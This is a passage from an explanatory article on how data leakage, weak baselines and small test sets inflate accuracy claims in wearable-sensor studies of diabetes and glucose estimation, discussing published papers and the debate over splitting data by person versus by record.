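For example, if *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, even the best possible rule, with all the constants known, would classify only about 76% of single records from new people correctly, since Φ(0.5 × √10 / √(2² + 1²)) ≈ 0.76. But any two people typically lie about 9 units apart across the ten features (2 × √20), while each person's records scatter by only 1 unit in any direction. A model trained on records from a handful of participants will therefore hardly ever confuse them. Splitting by record would give an accuracy of nearly 100%, although no model can exceed about 76% on single records from new people.

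Saeb and colleagues did not vary *a*, but a similar simulation in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) did vary the strength of the disease effect. It generated records for 20 people, first with no disease effect. Splitting by record gave an AUC of 0.80, and splitting by person gave 0.57. With a strong disease effect, the figures rose to 0.97 and 0.95. A model can therefore score high on a split by record whether it recognises the disease very well or not at all, and only the split by person distinguishes the two cases.

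### Thirty people with a smartphone

To test on real signals, Saeb and colleagues used a public dataset of 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. The phone's motion sensors produced 10,299 records, each covering 2.56 seconds and described by 561 features. They used a random forest to classify the activity in each record.

Splitting by record gave an error of about 2% with data from only two people, and the error barely changed as more people were added. Splitting by person gave an error of 27% with two people. This fell to 9% with all 30 people and two folds (the parts into which cross-validation divides the data), and to about 7% with 30 folds, when the model trained on data from nearly everyone.

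Each person did all six activities, so knowing who was carrying the phone would not reveal the label, as it would in pure identity confounding. The model benefited from training on other examples of the same person walking or climbing stairs. The 27% error also comes from training on one person and testing on another, so it partly reflects a lack of training data. The fairest comparison is probably 2% against 7%, which is still more than three times the error on new people. Diabetes studies are more exposed to identity confounding because all of a person's windows share one label, so identity alone is enough to get every window right.

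### How often published studies split by record

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed papers published since 2010 that used wearables or smartphones to predict clinical outcomes. They screened the first 200 of 369 search results, and 62 papers met their criteria. Twenty-eight of these (45%) split by record and 34 by person. Among the 47 papers with a usable accuracy figure, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by person.

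These numbers describe the literature in 2017 across many conditions and are not specific to diabetes. The papers also tackled different problems, some surely easier than others, so the difference between 5.6% and 13.0% does not measure how much the split inflates a result. The difference is, however, in the same direction as in the experiments that tried both splits on the same data. Splitting by record apparently did not discourage other researchers from citing a paper, as the median number of citations was 9.0 for papers that split this way and 10.5 for the rest.

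One rule they used to sort the papers is that a study with more cross-validation folds than participants must have split by record, because there are not enough people to fill the folds. A study that describes its folds as "stratified" may also have split by record. Stratifying gives each fold the same proportion of patients and healthy people as the whole dataset, but the same person can still appear in several folds.

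Splitting by record continued after the review. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) still called it common in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026) say in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* that stratified cross-validation that ignores which person each record came from is also common, and they measured its effect on ten algorithms.

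Their data have the same structure as the diabetes data, with several records and one fixed label per person, but come from laboratory cameras and force plates instead of wearables. All 72 participants had had knee ligament surgery. Each did between 5 and 10 valid trials of a sideways hopping test, 623 in total. The task was to tell from ten features of the movement whether the person was afraid of another injury. Half the participants had said in a questionnaire that they were. Always answering "not afraid" would be right for 52% of trials.

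| Algorithm | Accuracy split by record | Accuracy split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The left column comes from ten-fold cross-validation and the right column from leaving out one participant at a time. Karbalaie and colleagues also tried dividing the participants into three groups, and tuning each algorithm's settings on the training participants only. Both gave results close to the right column. Extra trees, a relative of the random forest, scored 0.64 and 0.65.

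The differences between algorithms fit the explanation that the models were recognising people. K-nearest neighbours copies the label of the most similar stored records, which is close to looking the person up, and it scored 22 percentage points higher with the split by record than with the split by person. Logistic regression draws a single flat boundary through the data, so it cannot treat each person as a separate case, and it scored only 6 points higher. (The paper's text gives the change for the two linear methods as 0.03 or less, but its results show 0.06 and 0.07.) The split by record therefore also misleads researchers who only want to know which algorithm is best. Extra trees beat logistic regression by 21 points with that split, but by only 2 with the split by person.

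These results come from a single dataset, and accuracy varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The team also chose the ten features from the pooled data before splitting it, so even 0.66 may be somewhat too high. Neither limitation explains the 25-point drop in accuracy on the same trials with the same algorithm.

### The case against splitting by person

Max Little, a mathematician at Aston University, reviewed the 2017 paper before publication and disagreed with its advice. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains his objection, the views of another reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's team.

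Little begins with the theory behind cross-validation, which assumes that all records are independent and come from the same distribution. If they are, a random split preserves both properties, and splitting by record gives a sound estimate of the error.

He then argues that records can cluster by person and still be independent. If each record is produced by picking a participant at random and then picking a value near that participant's average, the values cluster by participant, but no draw influences the next. He cites voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, where the correlation between successive measurements from the same person averaged only 0.06 in absolute value. Dependence between records is the main reason given for splitting by person, so he says the split isn't justified without it.

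Little argues that splitting by person also creates a problem. Removing someone from the training set removes a whole cluster of data, so the training and test sets no longer have the same distribution. For the voice feature he examined, he found that this mismatch was statistically significant for every person left out. The model may then lack part of the pattern it needs, and its error will be too high. If he is right, a gap between the results of the two splits could mean that splitting by person underestimates accuracy, and the result from splitting by record might be correct.

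Little's last argument is that splitting by person leaves other confounders in place, such as an age difference between patients and healthy participants. Readers may then trust the result because the researchers split the data in the recommended way. He would prefer researchers to find the confounder and deal with it directly. He suggests splitting the data both ways, by record and by person, and treating an unexpected gap between the results as a warning.

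### Replies, and a test that separates the two explanations

Varoquaux answers that the model's intended use should decide the split. He treats the person as a variable, Z, that affects the relationship between signal and label. If the model is meant for new patients, researchers want its error averaged over all possible values of Z, including people outside the study, so they must put all of each participant's data in either the training set or the test set. If the model will predict the future of someone whose past data it already has, they want the error for a given Z, so that person's data should appear in both sets.

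Varoquaux accepts Little's point that changing the split can reveal a confounder's effect but cannot remove it, and he describes one way to deal with the confounder. Older people move more in a brain scanner, so a program that estimates age from brain scans could be detecting movement. The researchers tested the program on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were unrelated. He also advises against leaving out one person at a time, since each test set is then tiny, and recommends holding out 10 to 20% of the data.

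Saeb's team replied that a small study split by record could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. As long as researchers recruit participants at random from the population they care about, a person left out of training fairly represents a future patient. Saeb's team concedes that splitting by person can still overstate accuracy, because developers often adjust a model after seeing its test results.

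Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed a test of whether the split by record is too optimistic or the split by person too pessimistic. They shuffle the diagnoses among the participants, giving all of a person's records the same new label, and retrain the model. Shuffling breaks the link between the signal and the disease but leaves each participant as recognisable as before. After many shuffles, a model that depends on the disease should score about 0.5 on average. If the scores stay well above that, the model is recognising people.

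They applied the test to the kind of data Little had described, with independent records scattered around each person's own average and no disease effect. With the data split by record, the model reached an AUC of 0.89. When the labels were shuffled, it scored at least that high in 47% of attempts, so the 0.89 was no evidence that the model recognized disease. Little's premise of independence held in these data, but splitting by record still badly overestimated how well the model would work on new patients.

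The records in Little's model are independent only for a fixed set of participants, and splitting by record correctly estimates the error on further records from those participants. In the wider population, two records from one person are correlated because they share that person's average. In the earlier notation, this correlation is b² / (b² + c²), or 0.8 when *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. The correlation of 0.06 between successive values in the voice recordings does not measure this, because it is based on departures from the person's own average.

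Little's other points still hold. A model may do badly on new people simply because it was trained on too few, as the fall from 27% to 9% in the smartphone experiment suggests. A poor score in a small study split by person therefore describes that model fairly, but the same method might do better in a larger study. His warning about age also applies to diabetes. Gragnaniello and colleagues split their data by person, which prevents a model from scoring well by identifying participants but does not remove the age difference between D1NAMO's two groups. Neither explanation can be ruled out for the 98.2% that Site and colleagues reported.

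### Models calibrated to their user

Some devices are meant to be calibrated to each user. Someone might prick a finger several times a day for a week while wearing a watch, let the model adjust to those readings, and afterwards rely on the watch alone. For such a device, the same person belongs in both the training and the test data, provided that the training data come first. Researchers could, for example, train on the first week and test on the second. A random split would still be wrong, as Saeb's team point out, because the model would use later readings to estimate earlier ones, which no device can do.

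This exception rarely applies to a study that claims to detect diabetes. Calibrating such a model to a new user would require knowing whether the user has diabetes, which is what the model is meant to predict. A model could instead compare a person's later data with a baseline from their healthy years, but testing it would require a follow-up study.

Studies of personal models should also describe the calibration the models depend on. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a closely related problem, estimating blood pressure from the pulse without an inflatable cuff. It cites a study in which fine-tuning to each patient reduced the error by up to 64%. It also warns that a device can look accurate because its user recalibrates it so often that it adds little to the cuff's own readings. For glucose, the description should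 include how many finger-pricks the user must supply and how long the accuracy lasts after the last one.

A small error after calibration does not prove that a model follows its user's glucose, either. *An Exploratory Study of Blood Glucose Estimation from Photoplethysmography Signals* (2026) describes a model trained on three people and fine-tuned on a fourth. The model's average error was low, but its agreement with the true readings was 0.014, where 1 is perfect.

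### Overlapping windows and neighbouring moments

*A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (Ha, Sanchez Shiromizu and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually explicit defence of using the same people's data for training and testing. The researchers measured the electrical properties of the finger in 96 healthy people and used these measurements to estimate blood pressure, not glucose. For their main comparisons, they put 90% of each person's data in the training set and 10% in the test set. One of the best models had an average error of 4.7 mmHg for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading.

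Ha and colleagues argue that whether a split leaks depends on what the researchers claim. They wanted to compare types of input and network within a defined group, and say they do not present the models as working on unseen people. They also tested the models on five people left out entirely, and trained other models with a split by person. They reported that performance fell in both cases.

The principle is sound, and Saeb's team and Varoquaux defend it too, but it covers less of the paper than Ha and colleagues suggest. The hopping study shows that a split with the same people on both sides can distort a comparison between algorithms, and Ha and colleagues used their split for such a comparison. They also conclude that their approach outperforms existing ring wearables, which goes beyond comparisons within one group.

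Overlap between windows causes a further problem, even for a personal model. Researchers often let windows overlap to get more records. If ten-second windows start every five seconds, each one shares half its signal with the window before and half with the window after. In a random 80/20 split, 96% of test windows then share some signal with at least one training window (1 − 0.2²), so the model is tested partly on data it was trained on. Potail and colleagues describe a confirmed case in PPG2ABP, a well-known blood pressure model whose published code splits overlapping ten-second windows at random.

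Ha and colleagues avoided this fault. Each of their samples consisted of five consecutive heartbeats, and after shuffling and splitting the samples, they removed any that shared a heartbeat with a sample on the other side of the split. But a test sample could still begin on the heartbeat right after a training sample ended. Blood pressure changes little in a second, so the training data may have included nearly the same values from just before and just after a test sample.

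Glucose usually changes even more slowly. Suppose a CGM supplies a label every five minutes and the researchers split the records at random. To estimate glucose at 10:05, a model may draw on training labels from 10:00 and 10:10 and estimate a value between them. It only needs slowly drifting features, such as skin temperature or sensor position, to match the record to its neighbours, so the pulse itself need not carry any information about glucose. Ramesh, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation*, found that models that looked competitive with randomly split windows collapsed under stricter splits.

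In the ring study, Ha and colleagues first tested personal models within a single session on 91 people. The best type had an average error of 4.47 mmHg across the blood pressure waveform. Five participants returned between 3 and 12 months after their first session and wore the ring on five consecutive days. On the third day, without recalibration, the error for these five was 11.1 mmHg. Part of the increase may reflect real changes in their bodies or a slightly different position of the ring, and five people are too few for a precise figure. The same changes would affect anyone who bought such a device, so a personal model needs testing on a later day, after the user has taken the sensor off and put it back on.

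## Glucose estimates compared with predicting the average

A model can score well on new people even if its sensor measures nothing, because most people's glucose stays within a fairly narrow range for most of the day. A watch with no sensor that always displayed 120 mg/dL would often be nearly right. A model must do clearly better than this baseline to show that it has learned something from the signal.

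### What a constant guess scores

Studies that estimate glucose usually report some of four measures. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, in mg/dL or mmol/L. Mean absolute relative difference (MARD) turns each error into a percentage of the true value before averaging, so the same error counts for more when glucose is low. R² compares the model with a constant guess at the average:

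R² = 1 − Σ(true − estimate)² / Σ(true − average)²

A perfect model scores 1 and the constant scores 0. A model whose squared errors are larger than the constant's scores below 0.

The fourth measure, the Clarke error grid, dates from 1987 and sorts estimates by their effect on treatment. Zone A contains estimates within 20% of the true value, along with those where both values are below 70 mg/dL. Zone B contains larger errors that would not lead to harmful treatment. An estimate in zone C would prompt unnecessary treatment, and one in zone D would miss dangerously low or high glucose. An estimate in zone E would lead to the opposite of the right treatment, such as giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low. Researchers often add zones A and B and call the total clinically acceptable.

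The invented readings below compare a constant guess with a device that always reads 20 mg/dL too high.

| True glucose (mg/dL) | Constant guess | Zone | Device reading 20 too high | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 120 | B | 105 | B |
| 105 | 120 | A | 125 | A |
| 110 | 120 | A | 130 | A |
| 125 | 120 | A | 145 | A |
| 135 | 120 | A | 155 | A |
| 160 | 120 | B | 180 | A |

The device and the constant both have an MAE of 20 mg/dL, a MARD of 17% and every estimate in zones A and B. But the device follows each rise and fall in glucose, and its owner could correct it by subtracting 20 mg/dL, while the constant is useless because it never changes. Only R² clearly distinguishes them, at 0.29 for the device and 0 for the constant.

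The constant does well on the grid because of how the zones are drawn. A guess of 120 falls in zone A when true glucose is between 100 and 150, in zone D when it is below 70 or at least 240, and in zone B otherwise. It never falls in C or E. Its share in zones A and B therefore depends almost entirely on how many readings in the study were extreme.

R² can also mislead. It can be near zero for a decent device if everyone in the study has almost the same glucose. When researchers pool readings from several people, a model can raise its R² by predicting each person's usual level. If half of the variance lies between people, predicting their individual averages gives an R² of 0.5 without tracking changes in anyone's glucose. The right baseline for a personal model is therefore the user's own average, and the right baseline for a model that receives earlier glucose readings is the most recent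 one.

### Five pulse-signal methods rebuilt

Ramesh and colleagues ran the same tests on five published methods for estimating glucose from PPG. They rebuilt each method from its paper because none of the original teams had released code. Two are neural networks that take the pulse wave itself as input: ResNet-34, which has 34 layers, and a smaller convolutional network. The other three first compute features. Two of these use XGBoost, one on features borrowed from speech recognition plus demographic variables, and the other on spectral, statistical and physiological features. The third uses partial least squares, a form of linear regression, and was designed for smartphone videos of the fingertip. The baseline always predicted the average glucose of the training set.

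The main dataset, VitalDB, comes from operations at Seoul National University Hospital and has both PPG and laboratory glucose for 4,626 people. Their glucose before surgery ranged from 44 to 525 mg/dL, with an average of 117 and a standard deviation of 44. Each glucose value came with 16 minutes of signal, and all windows cut from that signal had the same glucose value. The second dataset, MUST, has only 67 recordings from 23 people, with glucose between 88 and 183 mg/dL.

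Ramesh and colleagues split VitalDB into training and test sets in three ways. In the first, they assigned windows at random. In the second, they tested the models on people who had a recording from another session in the training set, and in the third, on people with no recordings in it. The table gives the R² for each split.

| Method | Random windows | Person seen in another session | Unseen people |
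|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| XGBoost, speech-type features and demographics | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost, spectral and other features | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Partial least squares | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Constant guess | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

Always predicting the training set's average glucose can give an R² below 0, because the test set's average may be different. On people not in the training set, this constant prediction had a mean absolute error of 26.4 mg/dL, compared with 25.4 mg/dL for the best of the five methods.

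The error grid barely showed this failure. On unseen people, 97.1% of ResNet-34's estimates were in zones A and B, compared with 97.4% for the constant prediction. With random windows, where ResNet-34's R² was 0.60, its share was 98.8%. Zone A alone is more informative, since ResNet-34's share there fell from 82% with random windows to 56% on unseen people, close to the constant prediction's 52%.

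Ramesh and colleagues also trained the models on all of VitalDB and tested them on MUST. Every method's estimates and every constant guess fell in zone A or B, but all the R² values were negative. The constant guess's MAE fell from 26 to 16 mg/dL only because glucose varies less in MUST.

These results cast doubt on much of the earlier literature. Ramesh and colleagues list 20 studies, and the 13 that give a share for zones A and B all report at least 98.5%. One of them reports 100% for people whose glucose ranged from 79 to 134 mg/dL and averaged 102, but always guessing 102 would also have scored 100%.

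### Why an earlier recording did not help

ResNet-34 did no better on people in its training data than on people outside it. A likely explanation is how VitalDB is labelled. When windows are split at random, a test window usually has neighbours in the training set from the same 16 minutes, all with the same glucose value, so a model can get the right answer by recognising the recording. A recording from another session has its own glucose value, so a model that recognises the person can only repeat an old one.

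Earlier glucose values predict later ones poorly unless people's glucose is stable between sessions. If both sessions have the same average and spread, and r is the correlation between people's earlier and later values, repeating the earlier value gives an R² of 2r − 1, which is worse than the constant prediction when r is below 0.5. On people it had seen before, ResNet-34 had an MAE of 36.2 mg/dL, compared with 30.6 for the constant prediction. This is consistent with the model having learned outdated values.

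Only 76 people had more than one recording, however, so each of the five rounds of testing involved about 15 people. The R² of −0.08 had a standard deviation of 0.22 between rounds. The test can rule out a large benefit from training on other recordings from the same person, but not a small one.

### What the rebuilt methods leave open

A rebuilt method may differ from the original in ways that the original paper does not describe, and this could explain a poor result. That is unlikely for ResNet-34, because with random windows the rebuilt version beat the R² of 0.40 that its developers had reported. It is less certain for the smaller network, which did no better than the constant even with random windows, although its developers had reported an MAE of 17.1 mg/dL on other data.

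The VitalDB patients were also under anaesthesia. Anaesthetic drugs and surgery change heart rate and the tension of the blood vessels, which could mask a weak effect of glucose on the pulse. The results may therefore understate how well glucose can be estimated from the pulse in healthy people sitting still, though nobody has shown this.

The results also don't show whether personal calibration works, because one earlier recording provides much less information than a week of finger-pricks. A week of readings would let a model learn how a person's pulse changes as glucose rises and falls.

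Other optical sensors may have a better physical basis. Ahmed and Noury (2026), in *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches*, reviewed 37 studies, 18 of which used PPG. They explain that the wavelengths common in PPG mostly reveal blood volume and the state of the vessels. Raman spectroscopy, which analyses how molecules change the wavelength of scattered laser light, can detect a pattern specific to glucose. They consider it less prone to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that happens to correlate with the answer in one dataset. But one of the five Raman studies found that accuracy fell when several people were involved.

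Ahmed and Noury used their own scoring scheme to rate 23 of the 37 studies at high risk of shortcut learning. One of their examples is a neural network trained on five people. Its typical error was 14 mg/dL on those people and between 25 and 69 mg/dL on others.

### Small errors in two wearable datasets

The fine-tuned model's estimates in *An Exploratory Study of Blood Glucose Estimation from Photoplethysmography Signals* hardly agreed with the true readings, although its MAE of 1.06 mmol/L (about 19 mg/dL) looks respectable. Lin's concordance, which is near 0 when estimates and true values do not move together, was 0.014. The researchers had smoothed the estimates by averaging each with earlier ones, which may have flattened them further.

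The study also reports that 25.6% of the estimates fall in zone E, which is hard to reconcile with the MAE. An estimate in zone E is wrong by at least 110 mg/dL, or 6.1 mmol/L. If 25.6% of the estimates were that far off, the MAE would be at least 1.56 mmol/L even if all the others were perfect. Unless the two figures come from different sets of estimates, one of them must be wrong. In either case, the concordance is a reason to be cautious about the estimates.

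*Development of Non-Invasive Continuous Glucose Prediction Models Using Multi-Modal Wearable Sensors* reported a much better score on BIGIDEAs, a public dataset of wristband and CGM readings from 16 people. Its best model had an R² of 0.73, a MARD of 7.1% and 99.4% of estimates in zones A and B. Two linear models that fitted the data poorly also had more than 99% of their estimates in those zones.

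The R² of 0.73 is well above that of always predicting the average, but it comes from a random split of five-minute records that put the same people in the training and test data. Some inputs summarised movement over the previous two hours, so neighbouring records shared 115 of those 120 minutes. The most important input was the wearer's sex. The paper relates this to known differences in how men and women regulate glucose. But sex does not change during the day, so on its own it cannot help a model follow a person's glucose, though in a group of 16 it can help the model tell people apart and guess their usual levels.

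A later analysis of BIGIDEAs, *Systematic Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Cross-Subject Glucose Prediction*, supports this reading. The researchers trained a separate model on each of ten people and tested it on five others. The models did poorly, and their errors grew with the difference between the training and test subjects' glucose distributions, as one would expect if each model had mainly learned one person's typical glucose. But training on a single person is a severe handicap, and a model trained on all ten might have done better.

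### Positive results on unseen people

Some studies report small errors on people absent from the training data. The XGBoost method with speech-type features reportedly achieved an MAE of 1.76 mg/dL and an R² of 0.99 when 217 people were split between training and test sets. If the split was as described, recognising people cannot explain the result. The MAE is still hard to believe, because ISO 15197, the international standard for finger-prick meters, allows errors of 15 mg/dL at ordinary glucose levels. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, the rebuilt method had an R² of 0.05 on unseen people.

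Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Dynamic Incremental Learning for Non-invasive Blood Glucose Estimation from Wearable Physiological Signals*. They recorded fingertip PPG and finger-prick glucose from 183 people over 285 days, split the data by person, and describe in detail how they kept the test participants out of every stage of training. The MAE was 0.64 mmol/L (about 12 mg/dL), and the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.88.

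The paper reports neither an R² nor the error of a constant guess, but a rough comparison is possible. Its root mean square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors, was 1.29 mmol/L. Always guessing the average would give an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of glucose, here 2.12 mmol/L. The implied R² is 1 − (1.29 / 2.12)², or about 0.63. This is much better than anything Ramesh and colleagues found on unseen people. If it holds up, the pulse carries considerable information about glucose.

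There are reasons to wait for a replication. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with ten rebuilt methods, but six of these had an RMSE above 2.12, and beating them proves little because a constant prediction would have done so too. The 5,224 four-second windows came from only about 520 recordings, each with a single glucose reading. One exclusion rule is also puzzling, because removing everyone with below-average signal quality would normally exclude about half of the participants, yet only seven of 190 were removed. All the data came from one centre, and other teams cannot check them until the promised release.

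Even if the R² of 0.63 were correct, it would not show what the model detects. About 31% of the participants had diabetes, and ages ranged from 21 to 96. A model that detected stiff arteries could give higher estimates for people who usually have higher glucose, without responding to changes in anyone's glucose. Zhang and colleagues could test this by correlating estimates with true values within each person across repeat visits. They followed six people for a week and report that the estimates tracked the glucose readings, but they show this in graphs and give no error or correlation.

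Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model That Combines ResNet and Transformer Architectures*, tested their model on far more people, 2,337 intensive-care patients who were not in the training set. The MARD was 15.2%, with 75.4% of estimates in zone A and close to 100% in zones A and B combined. But besides the pulse, the model received the patient's two previous glucose readings, the time between readings and their rate of change. A fair baseline would repeat the last reading, but the paper doesn't report one, so we can't tell how much the pulse added, if anything. The total for zones A and B doesn't help answer this, because the model's output was limited to 70 to 250 mg/dL, a range in which serious grid errors are rare.

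Chen and colleagues also cite an independent evaluation of Glucube, a commercial infrared glucose monitor. Among 105 people, it had a MARD of 20.3% and more than 95% of readings in zones A and B. The constant guess on VitalDB had a MARD of 22.5% and 97% in those zones. Figures like these therefore cannot show that Glucube measures glucose, although the comparison does not prove that it fails to, since the two groups of people differ. Regulators have warned the public about watches sold with similar claims.

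### What a sensor adds to age and body mass index

For detecting diabetes, the equivalent of predicting the average is predicting "no diabetes" for everyone. A more demanding baseline is a model that uses only age, sex and BMI, because pulse and heartbeat signals partly reflect these traits. The sensor's contribution is how much it improves on that model's predictions.

Few studies report results for the sensor alone, the basic facts alone and both together, but *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* does. Besides forecasting the disease, the study tested how well an ECG model recognises people who already have type 2 diabetes. It compared the model with the American Diabetes Association's risk test, a short questionnaire that covers age, sex, weight and a few other risk factors. The table gives the AUCs.

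| Group | ECG model | Risk test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients in Boston | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| UK Biobank | 0.735 | 0.761 | 0.797 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.787 |

Adding the ECG to the risk questionnaire raises its AUC by between 0.025 and 0.049. In UK Biobank, the combination would correctly rank about 80 of 100 pairs of one person with diabetes and one without, compared with 76 for the questionnaire alone. The gain is real but much smaller than the ECG model's own AUC of 0.735 might suggest. It was largest in Boston, where the researchers used a modified, possibly weaker version of the questionnaire.

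A watch would probably add less, because it records a single lead, meaning one electrical view of the heart, while a hospital ECG normally has twelve. The single-lead version of the model had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.69, below the questionnaire's in all three groups.

Wearables have done less well for insulin resistance, the weakened response to insulin that usually precedes type 2 diabetes. *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers* (2025) concludes that, across a whole population, adding wearable data may not significantly improve prediction over demographics alone. It suggests that step counts could help identify sedentary people, among whom its best model found 88% of cases, compared with 76% overall.

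Other studies report accuracy only for all inputs combined. *SweetDeep* (2025) describes a wearable diabetes screening system with an accuracy of 82.5%, but the system uses demographic and genetic information as well as sensor data. The sensors' contribution to that accuracy could be large or small.

Body measurements can also dominate a model meant to estimate glucose from light. Ahmed and Noury found that seven of the 37 studies they reviewed gave the model data such as age or BMI. In one of these, the researchers reported that BMI correlated more strongly with glucose than any feature of the optical signal. Ahmed and Noury recommend recording such data but keeping it out of the model. That makes sense for estimating current glucose, since BMI does not change between breakfast and lunch, but less sense for screening.

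Chen and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised diabetes with 72.8% accuracy from PPG alone and 76.3% once it also received age and blood pressure. These figures show how much accuracy improved when age and blood pressure were added. To measure how much PPG contributes beyond those two, the researchers would have had to train a third model on age and blood pressure alone.

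## How much one test set can show

When a sensor model beats its baseline by a few percentage points, the difference may be due to which people happened to be in the test set. Testing on more people reduces this effect of chance. Many studies instead emphasize their number of sensor-data windows, which can be hundreds of times larger than the number of people and makes the results look more certain than they are.

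### People and windows

A model tends to be right or wrong about all of one person's windows together. If it mistakes someone's pulse for that of a person with diabetes at ten o'clock, it will probably do so again at eleven. Another window from the same person therefore adds less information than a window from someone new. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an approximation for the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would carry the same information:

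effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of records, m is the average number per person, and ρ is the correlation between records from the same person. In their example, 30 people each supply 20 recordings of brain activity. If ρ is 0.6, the 600 recordings contain about as much information as 48 independent ones.

For accuracy, ρ measures how strongly the correctness of the model's predictions is correlated across windows from the same person. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of people divided by ρ, however many windows each person supplies. With 29 people and a ρ of 0.5, even a year of recording gives no more information about accuracy than 58 independent records would.

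Even a weak correlation widens the margin of error when each person supplies many records. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 400 texts, a success rate of 90% and a ρ of only 0.1. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points either way with 10 texts from each of 40 people, and 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight people.

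### Intervals for 29 people and for 154

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. Suppose a model classifies all 29 people in D1NAMO correctly. If its true accuracy on new people were p, the chance of 29 correct answers would be p²⁹, which falls to 2.5% when p is 0.88. The exact interval therefore runs from about 88% to 100%, so the model could still be wrong about one new person in nine.

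The interval for sensitivity is wider, because only nine of the 29 participants have diabetes. If the model classifies all nine correctly, its sensitivity could still be anywhere from 66% to 100%. A single test set with a fifth of the participants would contain about six people, and if the model classified all six correctly, the interval for its accuracy would run from 54% to 100%.

For larger test sets, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

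p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A test set made up of a fifth of the 768 women in the Pima table has 154 women. An accuracy of 80% on that test set has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%, which is wider than most published gaps between algorithms. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many people. Narrowing it to one percentage point either side would require a test set of about 6,100 women, eight times the number in the whole table.

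Two algorithms tested on the same women can be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest, because only the women on whom they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose one algorithm classifies 123 women correctly and the other 120, and they disagree on 15 women, of whom the first classifies nine correctly and the second six. A fair coin tossed 15 times would give a split at least that uneven 61% of the time, so the two-point lead is very weak evidence that the first algorithm is better.

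All these intervals account only for chance variation in who took part. They assume that the participants are a random sample of the people the model is meant for, and they do not account for leakage, wrong labels or an age difference between the groups.

### Rankings that change with the split

*A Sequential Data Preprocessing Pipeline for Diabetes Prediction* (AbdulAbbas, 2025) compared five algorithms on the Pima data. Random forest had the highest accuracy on a single 80:20 split (79.79%), while a neural network had the highest in five-fold cross-validation (77.81%). The paper interprets this as evidence that random forest is more consistent and the neural network more adaptable. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the two winning scores differ by only about two points. The size of the test set is also unclear, because no whole number of correct answers out of 154, the expected size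 of a 20% test set, gives 79.79%.

Goto (2024) measured this kind of variation directly in *Variation in prediction accuracy due to randomness in data division*. He split the Pima data 70:30 at random in 100 ways and trained 12 algorithms with various settings on each split, 33,600 models in all. He scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is high only if both are high. With default settings, AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple decision trees, scored from 0.51 to 0.76. Tuning the settings did not remove the variation. The table shows the six algorithms with the highest single scores.

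| Algorithm | Highest F1 | Rank by highest | Mean F1 | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.764 | 1 | 0.652 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 2 | 0.672 | 1 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.747 | 3 | 0.672 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.735 | 4 | 0.654 | 5 |
| Random forest | 0.733 | 5 | 0.659 | 3 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.729 | 6 | 0.654 | 4 |

A researcher who happened to use a favorable split could have published AdaBoost as the best method for these data, although on average it came sixth. The six means lie within 0.02 of each other. *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026) reports similar results on Pima. Its three ensemble methods had mean scores between 0.645 and 0.659 (F1 averaged over both classes), while the standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.025. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator,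 which determines the split and any random steps in training.

Goto proposes repeating the split until the mean score is known precisely. For one version of AdaBoost, 19 splits gave an interval of 0.626 to 0.678 for the mean. This compares algorithms more fairly than a single split does, but the interval describes the average over splits of the same 768 women. Enough splits would shrink it to almost nothing without adding any information about other women.

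### What each kind of cross-validation estimates

A stratified split, which keeps the proportion of people with diabetes the same in every part, matters most when cases are few. In a hypothetical example from Baygin and colleagues, 20 of 120 people have a disease and 18 people are set aside for testing. An ordinary random split puts about three cases in the test set, so each missed case lowers sensitivity by about 33 percentage points. By chance, the test set may contain only one case, and a model can then reach 94% accuracy without detecting it. Stratifying prevents this imbalance but adds no cases, and a wearable study must still keep each person's data in a single part.

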